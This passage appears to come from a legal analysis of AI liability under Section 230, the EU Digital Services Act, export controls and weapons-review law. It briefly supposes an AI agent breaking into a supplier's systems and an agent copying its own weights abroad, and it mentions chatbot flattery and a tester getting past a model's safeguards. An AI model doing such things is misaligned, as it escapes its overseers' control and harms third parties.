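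According to Reason, an American magazine, the former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it does not protect AI companies from claims over what their chatbots write. A company might reply that it is immune because the chatbot is the "other" provider of the content. The law professor Eugene Volokh has warned that this would leave claimants with no one to collect from, since the chatbot has no money.

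#### A model's own output

When a model invents an accusation, the company that runs the model has at least helped to create it. The company could argue that the model only remixes its training data, which other people wrote. A lawyer for Robby Starbuck, an activist who is suing Google for defamation, writes in the Daily Journal that this argument should fail if the false statement did not exist until the chatbot produced it. The lawyer has an obvious interest, but the reply is a good one, because people are responsible for a libel even though they also build their sentences from words they have met before.

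The most useful ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, in which investors who had lost money in a share scam alleged that Meta's AI tool had written part of the scammers' advertisements. In March 2026 a federal judge in California rejected Meta's Section 230 defence at that stage of the case because, although the scammers had supplied the idea, the extra wording was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day the judge accepted the defence in *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' material.

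According to Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), the *Bouck* investors got past Section 230 by alleging that Meta had made false statements of its own, but they still lost. In June the judge held that this allegation turned the case into a securities claim, which federal law barred them from bringing under state law.

It is harder to say how much the user's request matters. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March 2026, alleging that its chatbot Grok had turned photographs of them into sexual images. In *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, Miller (2026) expects the case to test the boundaries of Section 230. If the court follows *Bouck*, a user's prompt will not protect xAI, because Grok would have added what made the pictures illegal.

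The home-care agent's wrong dose is also a model's own output. The developer would have a better argument if the mistake had been in the integrator's instructions, because another company wrote those.

#### A model that repeats a web page

If a company's chatbot quotes a web page word for word and links to it, the information still comes from the page's author, so the company has a good claim to protection under Section 230. Goldman suggests reading *Bouck* to mean that Section 230 covers verbatim copies but not new material.

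Most answers are summaries, though, and a summary can contain errors that are not in its sources. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota company, is suing Google for libel over an AI Overview, the summary that Google displays above its search results. The courts have not yet decided whether the words in the overview count as Google's own. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled only that Google had tried too late to move the case out of state court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

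A Munich court, applying German law, treated Google's overview as Google's own content and not as a list of search results, Glyn Moody reports on the technology blog Techdirt. The overview had falsely tied two publishers to scams, apparently by confusing them with other companies, and had drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked pages. The ruling is not final, and Google told Connor, a journalist at the broadcaster DW, that it would appeal. Saving the linked pages along with the answer would help anyone in the publishers' position prove that the answer made claims the pages did not.

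#### Characters and agents that users make

Some services let users design characters or agents for other people to use. The user writes the character's name, description and instructions, so Section 230 probably protects the service from claims about those. But the service's own model writes what the character says. If a user tells a character to mock a particular teacher and it invents a criminal record for her, the libel came from the model, even though the user chose the target.

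Character Technologies, whose app works like this, did not plead Section 230 as a defence in *Garcia*. An interviewee told Fortune (2025) that this was a kind of admission that the defence probably fails for chatbots.

Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects services that recommend users' material. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that it did not protect TikTok's recommendations to a child, whereas *Suddeth* and earlier cases in California protect recommendations. In *Ryan v. X*, a California court held that a service can use AI to remove users' posts without losing its protection. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises companies to separate hosting content from generating it and to label what their AI writes.

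### Why so few courts have ruled

AI companies have rarely asked a court to decide whether Section 230 covers a model's output. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that a company has no reason to risk a bad precedent when it can win on other grounds, such as that no reasonable reader would take the output as fact. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), in Delaware Superior Court, has not produced a ruling on the question either. The judge refused in July to dismiss the case, relying on ordinary defamation precedents, according to Claims Journal (2026).

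Congress could settle whether Section 230 covers generative AI. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2023 to exclude it, but the bill lapsed. A defendant might cite the bill as a sign that the current law covers generative AI, although courts usually give little weight to failed bills.

The defence has also become less valuable. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot appeal immediately when a judge rejects its Section 230 defence. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will have to fight long and expensive lawsuits before they can appeal. Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, argues on the site that the law's main purpose was to end weak cases early.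 An AI company with a doubtful claim to protection now risks a full trial before any appeals court considers that claim.

### Suing over design: *K.G.M. v. Meta*

Plaintiffs can avoid Section 230 by suing over how a service works instead of the content it shows. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a young woman alleged that the design of Instagram, YouTube and other apps had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. A California judge dismissed her product liability claims before trial. According to SCOCAblog, the judge considered social media a service rather than a product because it isn't tangible, and thought negligence law could adapt better to new technology.

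The negligence claim went to a jury, which found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had designed their features carelessly. It awarded $6 million, according to Mealey's *Challenges To $6M Verdict Rejected In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). In June the judge refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict, citing substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform". The jurors had also been told repeatedly not to hold the companies liable for anything that Section 230 protects. Meta expects to win on appeal, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*.

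A plaintiff can therefore still win on negligence if a court calls an AI company's model a service, and she may be able to keep her product claim too. In *Neville v. Snap*, another California judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" for Snapchat and let product claims go ahead. A careful plaintiff will plead both negligence and product liability until a higher court decides the question.

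Claims about design fit a missing limit on doses or spending better than they fit a chatbot that flatters its users. A social media feed scrolls the same way whatever it shows, but flattery is part of the text the chatbot writes. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner expects AI companies to defend such cases mainly with the First Amendment, because Section 230 is a poor fit for text their own models wrote.

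### The EU's Digital Services Act

Article 6 of the DSA exempts a hosting service from liability for information that it stores at a user's request. The service loses the exemption if it learns that the information is illegal and doesn't quickly remove it or block access to it. Section 230 generally sets no such condition. Recital 18 denies the exemption for information that comes from the service itself, so a European company would also struggle to treat its model's output as someone else's information.

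The DSA puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce the risks they create for society, pay for annual independent audits, give approved researchers access to data and publish a record of their advertisements. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for designation.

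The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that this would have given OpenAI a liability shield and implied that other people supply the model's output. The point is sound but slightly overstated, because the shield in Article 6 depends on who supplied the disputed information. Facebook, for example, is a very large platform but is still liable for its own statements.

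It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan, relying on reporting by Politico, thinks it covers retrieval but perhaps not conversation. On this reading, a request for the names of local candidates would fall under the DSA, while a discussion of whom to vote for might not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, read the designation more broadly. They note that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and did not appear to separate its functions. OpenAI must also assess risks from systems related to its search engine, and they argue the chat function could be one. Their reading seems more practical, since ChatGPT can search the web without being asked, and a user may not notice when it does.

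Some of the duties fit a chatbot badly. For example, very large services that recommend content must offer an option that does not rely on profiling the user. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that users can switch off ChatGPT's memory of earlier sessions, but that it will still use whatever they reveal in the current one.

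OpenAI answers mainly to the Commission for these duties. Article 54 lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the DSA, but it does not cover outsiders such as the home-care supplier.

### Sites that host weights and stores that sell agents

A site that stores other people's weights for download has a good claim to be a host, because the uploader supplies the file. The site can lose its exemption from liability once it knows that a file is illegal. A notice that a model exists to produce images of child abuse should be enough to give it that knowledge, but a notice that a model misreads decimal commas probably is not, because a model can work badly without being illegal.

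Some sites also run the models for visitors. The site's own computers generate the output, so the site can no longer claim that it only stored what others uploaded.

Stores that sell agents are more exposed to liability, because they present the products and often take the payment. Article 8(4) of the Product Liability Directive treats an online marketplace like a distributor if an average consumer would believe the product came from the marketplace itself or from a trader under its authority or control. The marketplace is then liable, but only as a last resort.

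Suppose a store advertises the home-care agent as "our care assistant" and mentions the foreign integrator only in the small print. If the integrator has no importer or representative in the EU and the store cannot say who supplied the agent, the patient can claim the €122,000 from the store. The store can avoid this fairly easily by displaying the seller's name prominently and keeping good records of who supplied the agent. These precautions will not protect a store that sells the agent under its own brand, because it is then a manufacturer.

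American law on marketplaces developed around physical goods. In *Bolger v. Amazon*, a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for an exploding laptop battery sold by another seller. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* links that result to Amazon's role in distributing tangible products, so a store that only transmits software could argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it.

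The closest case to an agent store is *U.S. v. EZLynk*. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes EZLynk as a type of app store. Its programs change how vehicles run, and the government sued because some of them switched off emission controls. In August 2025 an appeals court let the case continue despite Section 230 because the company had allegedly worked with the makers of those programs. A store that helps sellers build their agents would run a similar risk.

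### Purchases and intrusions

Platform law deals with information that someone publishes, stores or looks up. An agent can also spend money or enter a computer, and it is unclear whether platform law covers these actions. A patient who complains about €15,000 of unwanted purchases is not trying to hold anyone liable as a publisher or speaker, although an AI company could argue that each order was a message and therefore information that the user supplied. The DSA leaves a similar gap, because its hosting exemption covers stored information and none of its duties determines who pays for an unwanted order.

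In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit reached a result much like a platform's immunity without using platform law. Perplexity, an AI company, offers an agent that shops in users' password-protected Amazon accounts on their instructions. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and alleged that the agent did not identify itself as AI. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order in August 2026 because the agent is "a tool, not a person" and the user, not Perplexity, probably accessed Amazon's computers.

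The court limited its ruling to that law and those facts. McCarthy (2026) stresses in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court left open whether Perplexity might have to pay damages for what its agent does. In a comment on the same post, Goldman predicts that courts will look closely at how much an agent's supplier helps its users, and that a supplier that does too much will become the responsible party. Nobody yet knows how much help would make a supplier responsible. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against the agent's users.

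The Ninth Circuit's reasoning works when a user asked for what the agent did. It is much less helpful if the home-care agent breaks into the supplier's computers while trying to place an order, because neither the patient, the care company, the developer nor the integrator chose to break in. On Techdirt, Masnick reports a general view that the hacking law is unlikely to apply to AI companies in such cases, partly because it requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. The supplier would have to sue for ordinary negligence, which is difficult to win for pure economic loss.

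## Classifying a model for export

Governments use export controls to keep certain goods, software and know-how from foreign buyers who might use them for military purposes. Cremean (2026) defines the American controls as federal regulations on the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. These controls classify the item and how it moves, regardless of whether it causes harm. A company can therefore break the rules without hurting anyone, or follow them all and still sell a dispenser that gives wrong doses.

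The exporter, meaning whoever sends the item abroad or later passes it on, is responsible to the government. In the United States, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

### Four steps under the American rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover items with both civilian and military uses. Weapons are on separate lists.

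The first step is to decide whether the item is hardware, software or technology. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The home-care dispenser is hardware and its control program is software. Model weights are harder to classify because they are neither instructions that someone wrote nor a manual that someone can read. The Bureau treated them as technology the one time it listed them.

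The classification affects a developer's own staff. If a company reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. This rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. The June 2026 Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that direct access to weights is probably a release of technology. If so, a developer might need a licence before a foreign engineer could work on its most advanced model.

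The second step is to check whether the item is published. Technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction are generally outside the regulations. Weights on a public download page normally qualify for this exclusion, but weights that go only to approved customers do not, and a licence that forbids redistribution puts the exclusion in doubt. An integrator that fine-tunes a published model without publishing the result probably cannot rely on the exclusion for the new file.

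Each entry on the control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 3A090 for advanced chips. The first digit gives the field, and the letter shows whether the entry covers equipment (A), software (D) or technology (E). Items that the regulations cover but no entry describes fall under EAR99, and exporters can send them to most countries without a licence.

The last step is to check the recipient and the use. Even an EAR99 item may need a licence if it is going to an embargoed country or to a person or company on a government blacklist, or if it is intended for a use such as weapons of mass destruction. The Bureau can also send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular transaction with immediate effect.

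### The short life of ECCN 4E091

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the US government added model weights to its export control list for the first time. The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It would not have covered the home-care developer's model, which was trained with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, although that is well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

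The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which created the entry, covered both weights sent out of the United States and weights that companies produced abroad in data centres with controlled American chips. It included fine-tuned and compressed versions, so a foreign integrator could not have escaped the rule by adapting the model. Companies from listed partner countries could receive weights without a licence if they stored them in a secure facility outside the countries of greatest concern. The rule also warned cloud companies that they might be helping to break the law if they supplied computing to train a covered model for a customer from outside the partner countries.

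*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, criticises the published-weights exclusion for leaving most open-source AI development uncontrolled. It did, but a licence requirement for a file that anyone can download would have been almost impossible to enforce.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the head of the Bureau told its officers not to enforce the rule, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which left exporters unsure how much of it still applied. The Bureau formally removed 4E091 only on 19 November 2026, when it confirmed that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Many accounts nevertheless date the rescission to the May 2025 announcement.

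### The November 2026 rule

The rule that removed 4E091, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is mainly about chips. A Chinese company needs an American licence to buy the most advanced ones, but it could rent the same chips in a data centre in a third country and use them over the internet. The rule is meant to close this route. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while the Bureau accepts comments until 19 January 2027.

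Under the rule, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are for a data centre that will supply significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of those places. The Bureau decides each application on its merits.

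The licensing duty continues after the sale. If a data centre operator buys chips for other customers and later starts to supply significant computing to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change. Operators that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to future exports. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt.

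According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing the chips between linked buildings.

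The threshold measures computing capacity, not how the customer uses it. At 40 per cent of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 760 H100s would take more than six years to train the home-care developer's model, but less than three hours to do the integrator's fine-tuning. The rule therefore applies far below the scale of frontier training. That is defensible if the aim is also to limit how many copies of a finished model a customer can run, and the Bureau mentions running models as well as training them.

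The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files the required reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

### What control over weights remains

No entry on the American list now covers model weights as such. Unpublished weights are still subject to the regulations, so the rules on recipients and uses apply to them. A developer still could not lawfully send unpublished weights to a blacklisted foreign military-intelligence agency, even though entry 4E091 is gone.

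According to Akin Gump, guidance from May 2025 means that Americans may need a licence to support the training of a model for companies from China and other embargoed countries, if they know that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A developer's engineers could break this rule without sending any weights abroad.

The government can also still send "is informed" letters, which it has already done once to restrict models.

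### Whether API access is an export

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the licence requirement as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

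The government said a tester had got past Fable's safeguards and obtained something close to a working cyberweapon. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, as Brittany Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic got its customers back, but the decision didn't settle whether a company exports a model when a foreigner types a question into it.

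In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless presents the government's argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a persuasive argument that a model can be a controlled item, but it does not show that answering a prompt transfers the model, since the user receives only the answer and not the weights.

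The Bureau's own past positions also count against the government. The Harvard essay cites a 2016 rule under which potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. It also notes that the Bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not cover such use.

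The government has a better argument based on distillation, which means training a new model on many of another model's answers. If a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through its API, giving it access looks more like transferring the model slowly. The Harvard essay replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the regulations do not treat sharing object code with a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export, although an API user abroad does not receive object code either.

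Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some answers are themselves controlled technology. If a model explains how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation may be information "necessary" for developing it. This theory would let the government control dangerous answers, but not an answer about a medicine dose. It also fits the June letter poorly, because the letter named the two models rather than a category of answer.

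The essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published software. That seems doubtful, because a company has to give up control of the weights to qualify, and the public could use the models but not obtain them.

### China's Announcement No. 48

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October 2026 (商务部, 2026). It contains both a proposal and a duty already in force.

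The proposal would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in biomedicine and solar power. Fourteen of the 40, including AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, would be prohibited, according to a ministry spokesperson's answers reproduced in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The other 26, including AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, would need a licence. Most entries have specific technical thresholds, and the controls would not cover products made with a listed technology.

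The duty is to register exports of any of these 40 technologies with the ministry beforehand. It has applied since the day of the announcement, even to exports that had already begun. An exporter must register in these situations:

- It transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
- It licenses the technology for use abroad.
- The technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity.
- The ministry has told it to register.

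The exporter has to identify the recipient, the country, the technology, its purpose and the expected price. Registration gives the ministry a record of who is sending what to whom, but it is not a licence. The comment period on the draft ended on 15 November, but the registration duty continues until the revised catalogue takes effect.

The ministry has been clearer than the US government about APIs. A spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Once the catalogue applies, installing a restricted model on a customer's premises abroad will count as a technology export. Offering it through an API, an app or a subscription service will not, and neither will "lightweight" installation on a user's device. If a Chinese company installs the model on its own cloud servers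 abroad, it can use an automatic licence.

The two systems also treat publication differently. China's draft, like the American rules, excludes technology that is already public. But it would still require a licence to release restricted technology as open source for the first time. The licence would be automatic, and the ministry intends to grant it almost immediately. This would give the ministry a chance to learn of a release before it happens, which the American exclusion does not give regulators.

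### The EU's dual-use list

The EU controls dual-use exports under Regulation 2021/821, which lists items by their technical features. The original list had no entry specifically for model weights. Exporters may still need a licence for unlisted items, for example if they know the items are for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in an embargoed country. Making listed software or technology available online to someone outside the EU also counts as an export. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, reported during the Biden presidency that the European Commission was completing a risk assessment to decide whether AI needed export controls. The Commission updates the list regularly, so exporters should check the current version before each new type of shipment.

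### Shipping the dispenser, selling access and publishing

In one variant of the home-care case, the developer and the integrator are both American, and the integrator ships the dispenser abroad with the weights on board. No entry on the export control list covers the weights, and a household device doesn't need a chip anywhere near the controlled level. The integrator can therefore probably ship the dispenser to most countries without a licence, after checking the buyer, the intended use and any other controlled parts, such as encryption.

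A German integrator that builds American weights into a German dispenser may also have to comply with American export rules. These rules usually apply to a foreign product only if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for the most heavily embargoed countries. This threshold is known as the *de minimis* level. If a €2,000 dispenser contained €400 of controlled American content, the share would be 20 per cent, and the integrator would need an American licence only for the embargoed countries. For most destinations, unlisted weights do not count as controlled content.

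The November rule has no *de minimis* level. As Morrison Foerster explains, an advanced American chip remains covered after a foreign company builds it into a server, however small its share of the server's value. This affects the data centre that runs the model but not the dispenser in the patient's home.

In the traditional American view, nothing controlled has left the country if the developer keeps the weights and the dispenser calls the developer's API from abroad. The November rule might still matter if the developer uses a foreign data centre and has large Chinese customers, because "indirect" access to computing power could include access through a model. A few thousand dispensers that each calculate a dose several times a day would fall far below the threshold.

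| What happens | United States | China, once the draft catalogue takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| A dispenser goes abroad with weights on board | Usually no licence | No licence if this is lightweight installation on a device |
| A foreign customer installs the weights on its own servers | Usually no licence | Licence for a restricted model |
| A foreign customer uses the API | Traditionally not an export, but disputed since June 2026 | Not a technology export |
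| The developer publishes the weights | Outside the regulations | Automatic licence for a restricted model's first release |

China and the United States now reach similar results for ordinary commercial models. They differ most over private transfers of advanced weights. China proposes to license these transfers, while the United States has dropped its only list entry for such weights.

### Controls at chokepoints

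A government that wants to limit dangerous models must decide what to control. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints, which are stages of production that rivals cannot easily bypass. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, names as chokepoints access to chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and know-how about models. It expects controls there to raise China's costs and delay its progress.

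Chips suit this approach better than model weights do. A chip is a physical object that only a few factories can make, and a buyer who wants twice the computing power needs twice as many chips. Weights can be copied freely, so a single leaked copy of a model can supply everyone.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects that developers can get around a shortage of chips with more efficient methods. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released highly competitive models despite the controls. The example shows that controls do not stop a capable laboratory, but it does not show that they have no effect. Chatham House accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing resources, and efficient methods also help laboratories with plenty of chips, so a company with too few can still fall behind.

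A more serious difficulty is that capability also spreads through published models. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, accepts that controls can buy time and protect sensitive military technology, but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI when developers everywhere adapt one another's open models. Chip controls can delay the next model but have no effect on one that is already on thousands of computers.

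Another article in Just Security points out that controlling publication itself would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. The dispute now extends to models coming into the United States. In September 2026 Lawfare reported that the Treasury Secretary had described sanctions as "on the table" in the argument over Chinese open models, and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations had warned against broad restrictions.

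A chokepoint also limits access only while the government maintains the restrictions. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to sell certain chips to China and Macau. Ten months later the bureau restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. The bureau can refuse licences under both policies, so their combined effect depends on its decisions in individual cases.

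### Weights as speech

An American licence requirement for publishing weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. If weights have the same protection, requiring a licence to publish them could be a prior restraint, a form of censorship before publication that courts are especially suspicious of.

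The comparison with source code is imperfect, mainly because weights also do things that express no idea, such as setting a dose in the home-care dispenser. A weaker objection is that a programmer can learn how source code works by reading it, but nobody can do this with several hundred billion numbers. Nobody can read the groove of a vinyl record either, and the music on it is still protected. Even the *Junger* court accepted that national security could sometimes justify restrictions on code.

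Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. These protections could resemble those in older film censorship cases. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), for example, the US Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof.

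*Freedman* allows a brief restraint while a court decides, so these protections would still allow emergency action. If a model could help attackers break into a power station, the government would not have to spend weeks in court before restricting it. The protections would have made a considerable difference in June 2026. According to the Harvard essay, the letter to Anthropic was confidential and cited a rule on military-intelligence uses without identifying any such use. The restriction lasted 18 days. If the government had been required to justify it promptly in court, a judge would have tested its evidence about the safeguards, which was the point in dispute.

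Such protections would be most useful for published weights. They fit private sales less well, because a developer that licenses a model to one foreign integrator is delivering a commercial product and has little to do with public debate.

### Harm without an export

Export law would do little to help the supplier that lost €900,000 in the home-care case. If the agent ran on American servers and disrupted the computers of a supplier in Germany, its commands would cross the border but the model's weights would not, and an ordinary message to an ordering system is not controlled technology. Even if a court accepted the broad theory behind the June letter, the export would be the service to the foreign customer, and the damage to the supplier would not affect the classification.

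The rules also assume that someone decides to send the item. If an agent copied its own weights to a server abroad, they would leave the country without any employee choosing to export them. Whether the developer would be the exporter is untested. The answer might not matter for unlisted weights, which need no licence for most destinations.

Even a clear violation would not help an injured person. If the integrator shipped the dispenser to an embargoed country without a licence, the US government could prosecute it, but any fine would go to the government, not to a patient who received a wrong dose. The violation also would not create a presumption of defect under the EU's Product Liability Directive, because an export licence does not protect patients from overdoses. For the same reason, an integrator with every necessary licence could not use its licences to show that its dispenser was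 safe.

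## Reviewing a model that is built into a weapon

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, covers what an armed force may do with a model, whereas export rules cover where the model goes. In the military variant of the home-care case, a defence contractor builds the developer's model into a tool that uses drone images and intelligence reports to produce a ranked list of possible targets. An officer then chooses a target and orders the strike. The EU AI Act excludes military systems, so the main legal check before anyone uses the tool is a review by the government whose forces want it.

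### The duty to review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but its Department of Defense reviews new weapons under its own policy.

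The duty to review a weapon falls on the state, not on the companies that supply it. A government that buys a weapon has to review it even if the seller's government has already done so. No outside body checks the result, and the state doesn't have to publish it, so the family of someone killed in a strike may never learn whether a review took place.

Governments have spent years discussing how to apply these rules to autonomous weapons. They meet in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms. The group's draft *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) provided that states "should" review lethal autonomous weapon systems, in addition to their legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, wanted the words about existing obligations deleted.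 It pointed out that Article 36 already makes reviews compulsory, and wanted the draft's other requirements to become binding too.

### What the reviewers examine

Reviewers have to decide what to review. The developer's model is a poor choice because it has no typical military use and can summarise both novels and intelligence reports. Reviewers can judge much better what will happen in a strike by examining the whole weapon system, including the drone, the ranking tool, the missile and the officer's instructions. If a government approved the drone and the missile years earlier, it makes sense to review the ranking tool as a change to the existing system.

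A review covers the weapon's normal or expected use. The state does not have to foresee every misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. For the ranking tool, expected use includes the terrain, the kinds of target, the quality of the images and the time an officer has to check each recommendation. A state can approve a weapon with conditions, such as use only far from towns.

Under Article 51 of the protocol, an attack is indiscriminate if it uses a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. A missile that lands where the officer aims it may pass easily. The ranking tool is harder to assess, because its accuracy depends on its surroundings. Imagine that it lists 95 per cent of the military vehicles it sees and wrongly lists 2 per cent of the civilian ones:

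| | Open country | City |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 100 | 100 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 100 | 9,900 |
| Military vehicles on the list | 95 | 95 |
| Civilian vehicles on the list | 2 | 198 |
| Share of the list that is military | 98% | 32% |

The software and its error rates are the same in both places, but in the city two out of three vehicles on the list are civilian. A government that relied on tests in open country for its review would learn very little about the city.

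The *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), addresses this problem for fully autonomous weapons. The ICRC supports a draft ban on using them where their effects cannot be "anticipated and limited", and supports testing in realistic and varied conditions. Better image recognition would not fully solve the problem, because an object can be a military target only temporarily. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. It would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A ranking tool could also treat the bus as a target after the soldiers had left, and an officer working from yesterday's reports might not notice.

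#### After an update

Article 36 does not mention updates, although a modified weapon can count as a new one. The experts' draft offers a workable test by recommending a review of any change that significantly affects how the system identifies, selects and engages targets, or that alters its expected effects. Unlike the EU's rule for new model providers, this test has no compute threshold.

If the contractor redesigns the tool's menus, the government probably doesn't need a new review, unless the new layout makes officers approve targets faster. Retraining the model on images from a different region should trigger a review, and so should a new version of the underlying model, even if the contractor hasn't changed its own code. This is a good reason to keep a fixed copy of the weights inside the military network instead of calling an API whose model the developer can change overnight.

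Frequent reviews take time that an army at war may not have. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) starts from the familiar lesson of Ukraine that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries do. One compromise is to approve a range of changes in advance and repeat a standard set of tests after each update, with a full review only if the results fall outside agreed limits. This works for gradual improvement but is less safe for a system that keeps learning during a mission, because nobody can test the version that will fire. The experts' draft therefore provides that such a system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human involvement.

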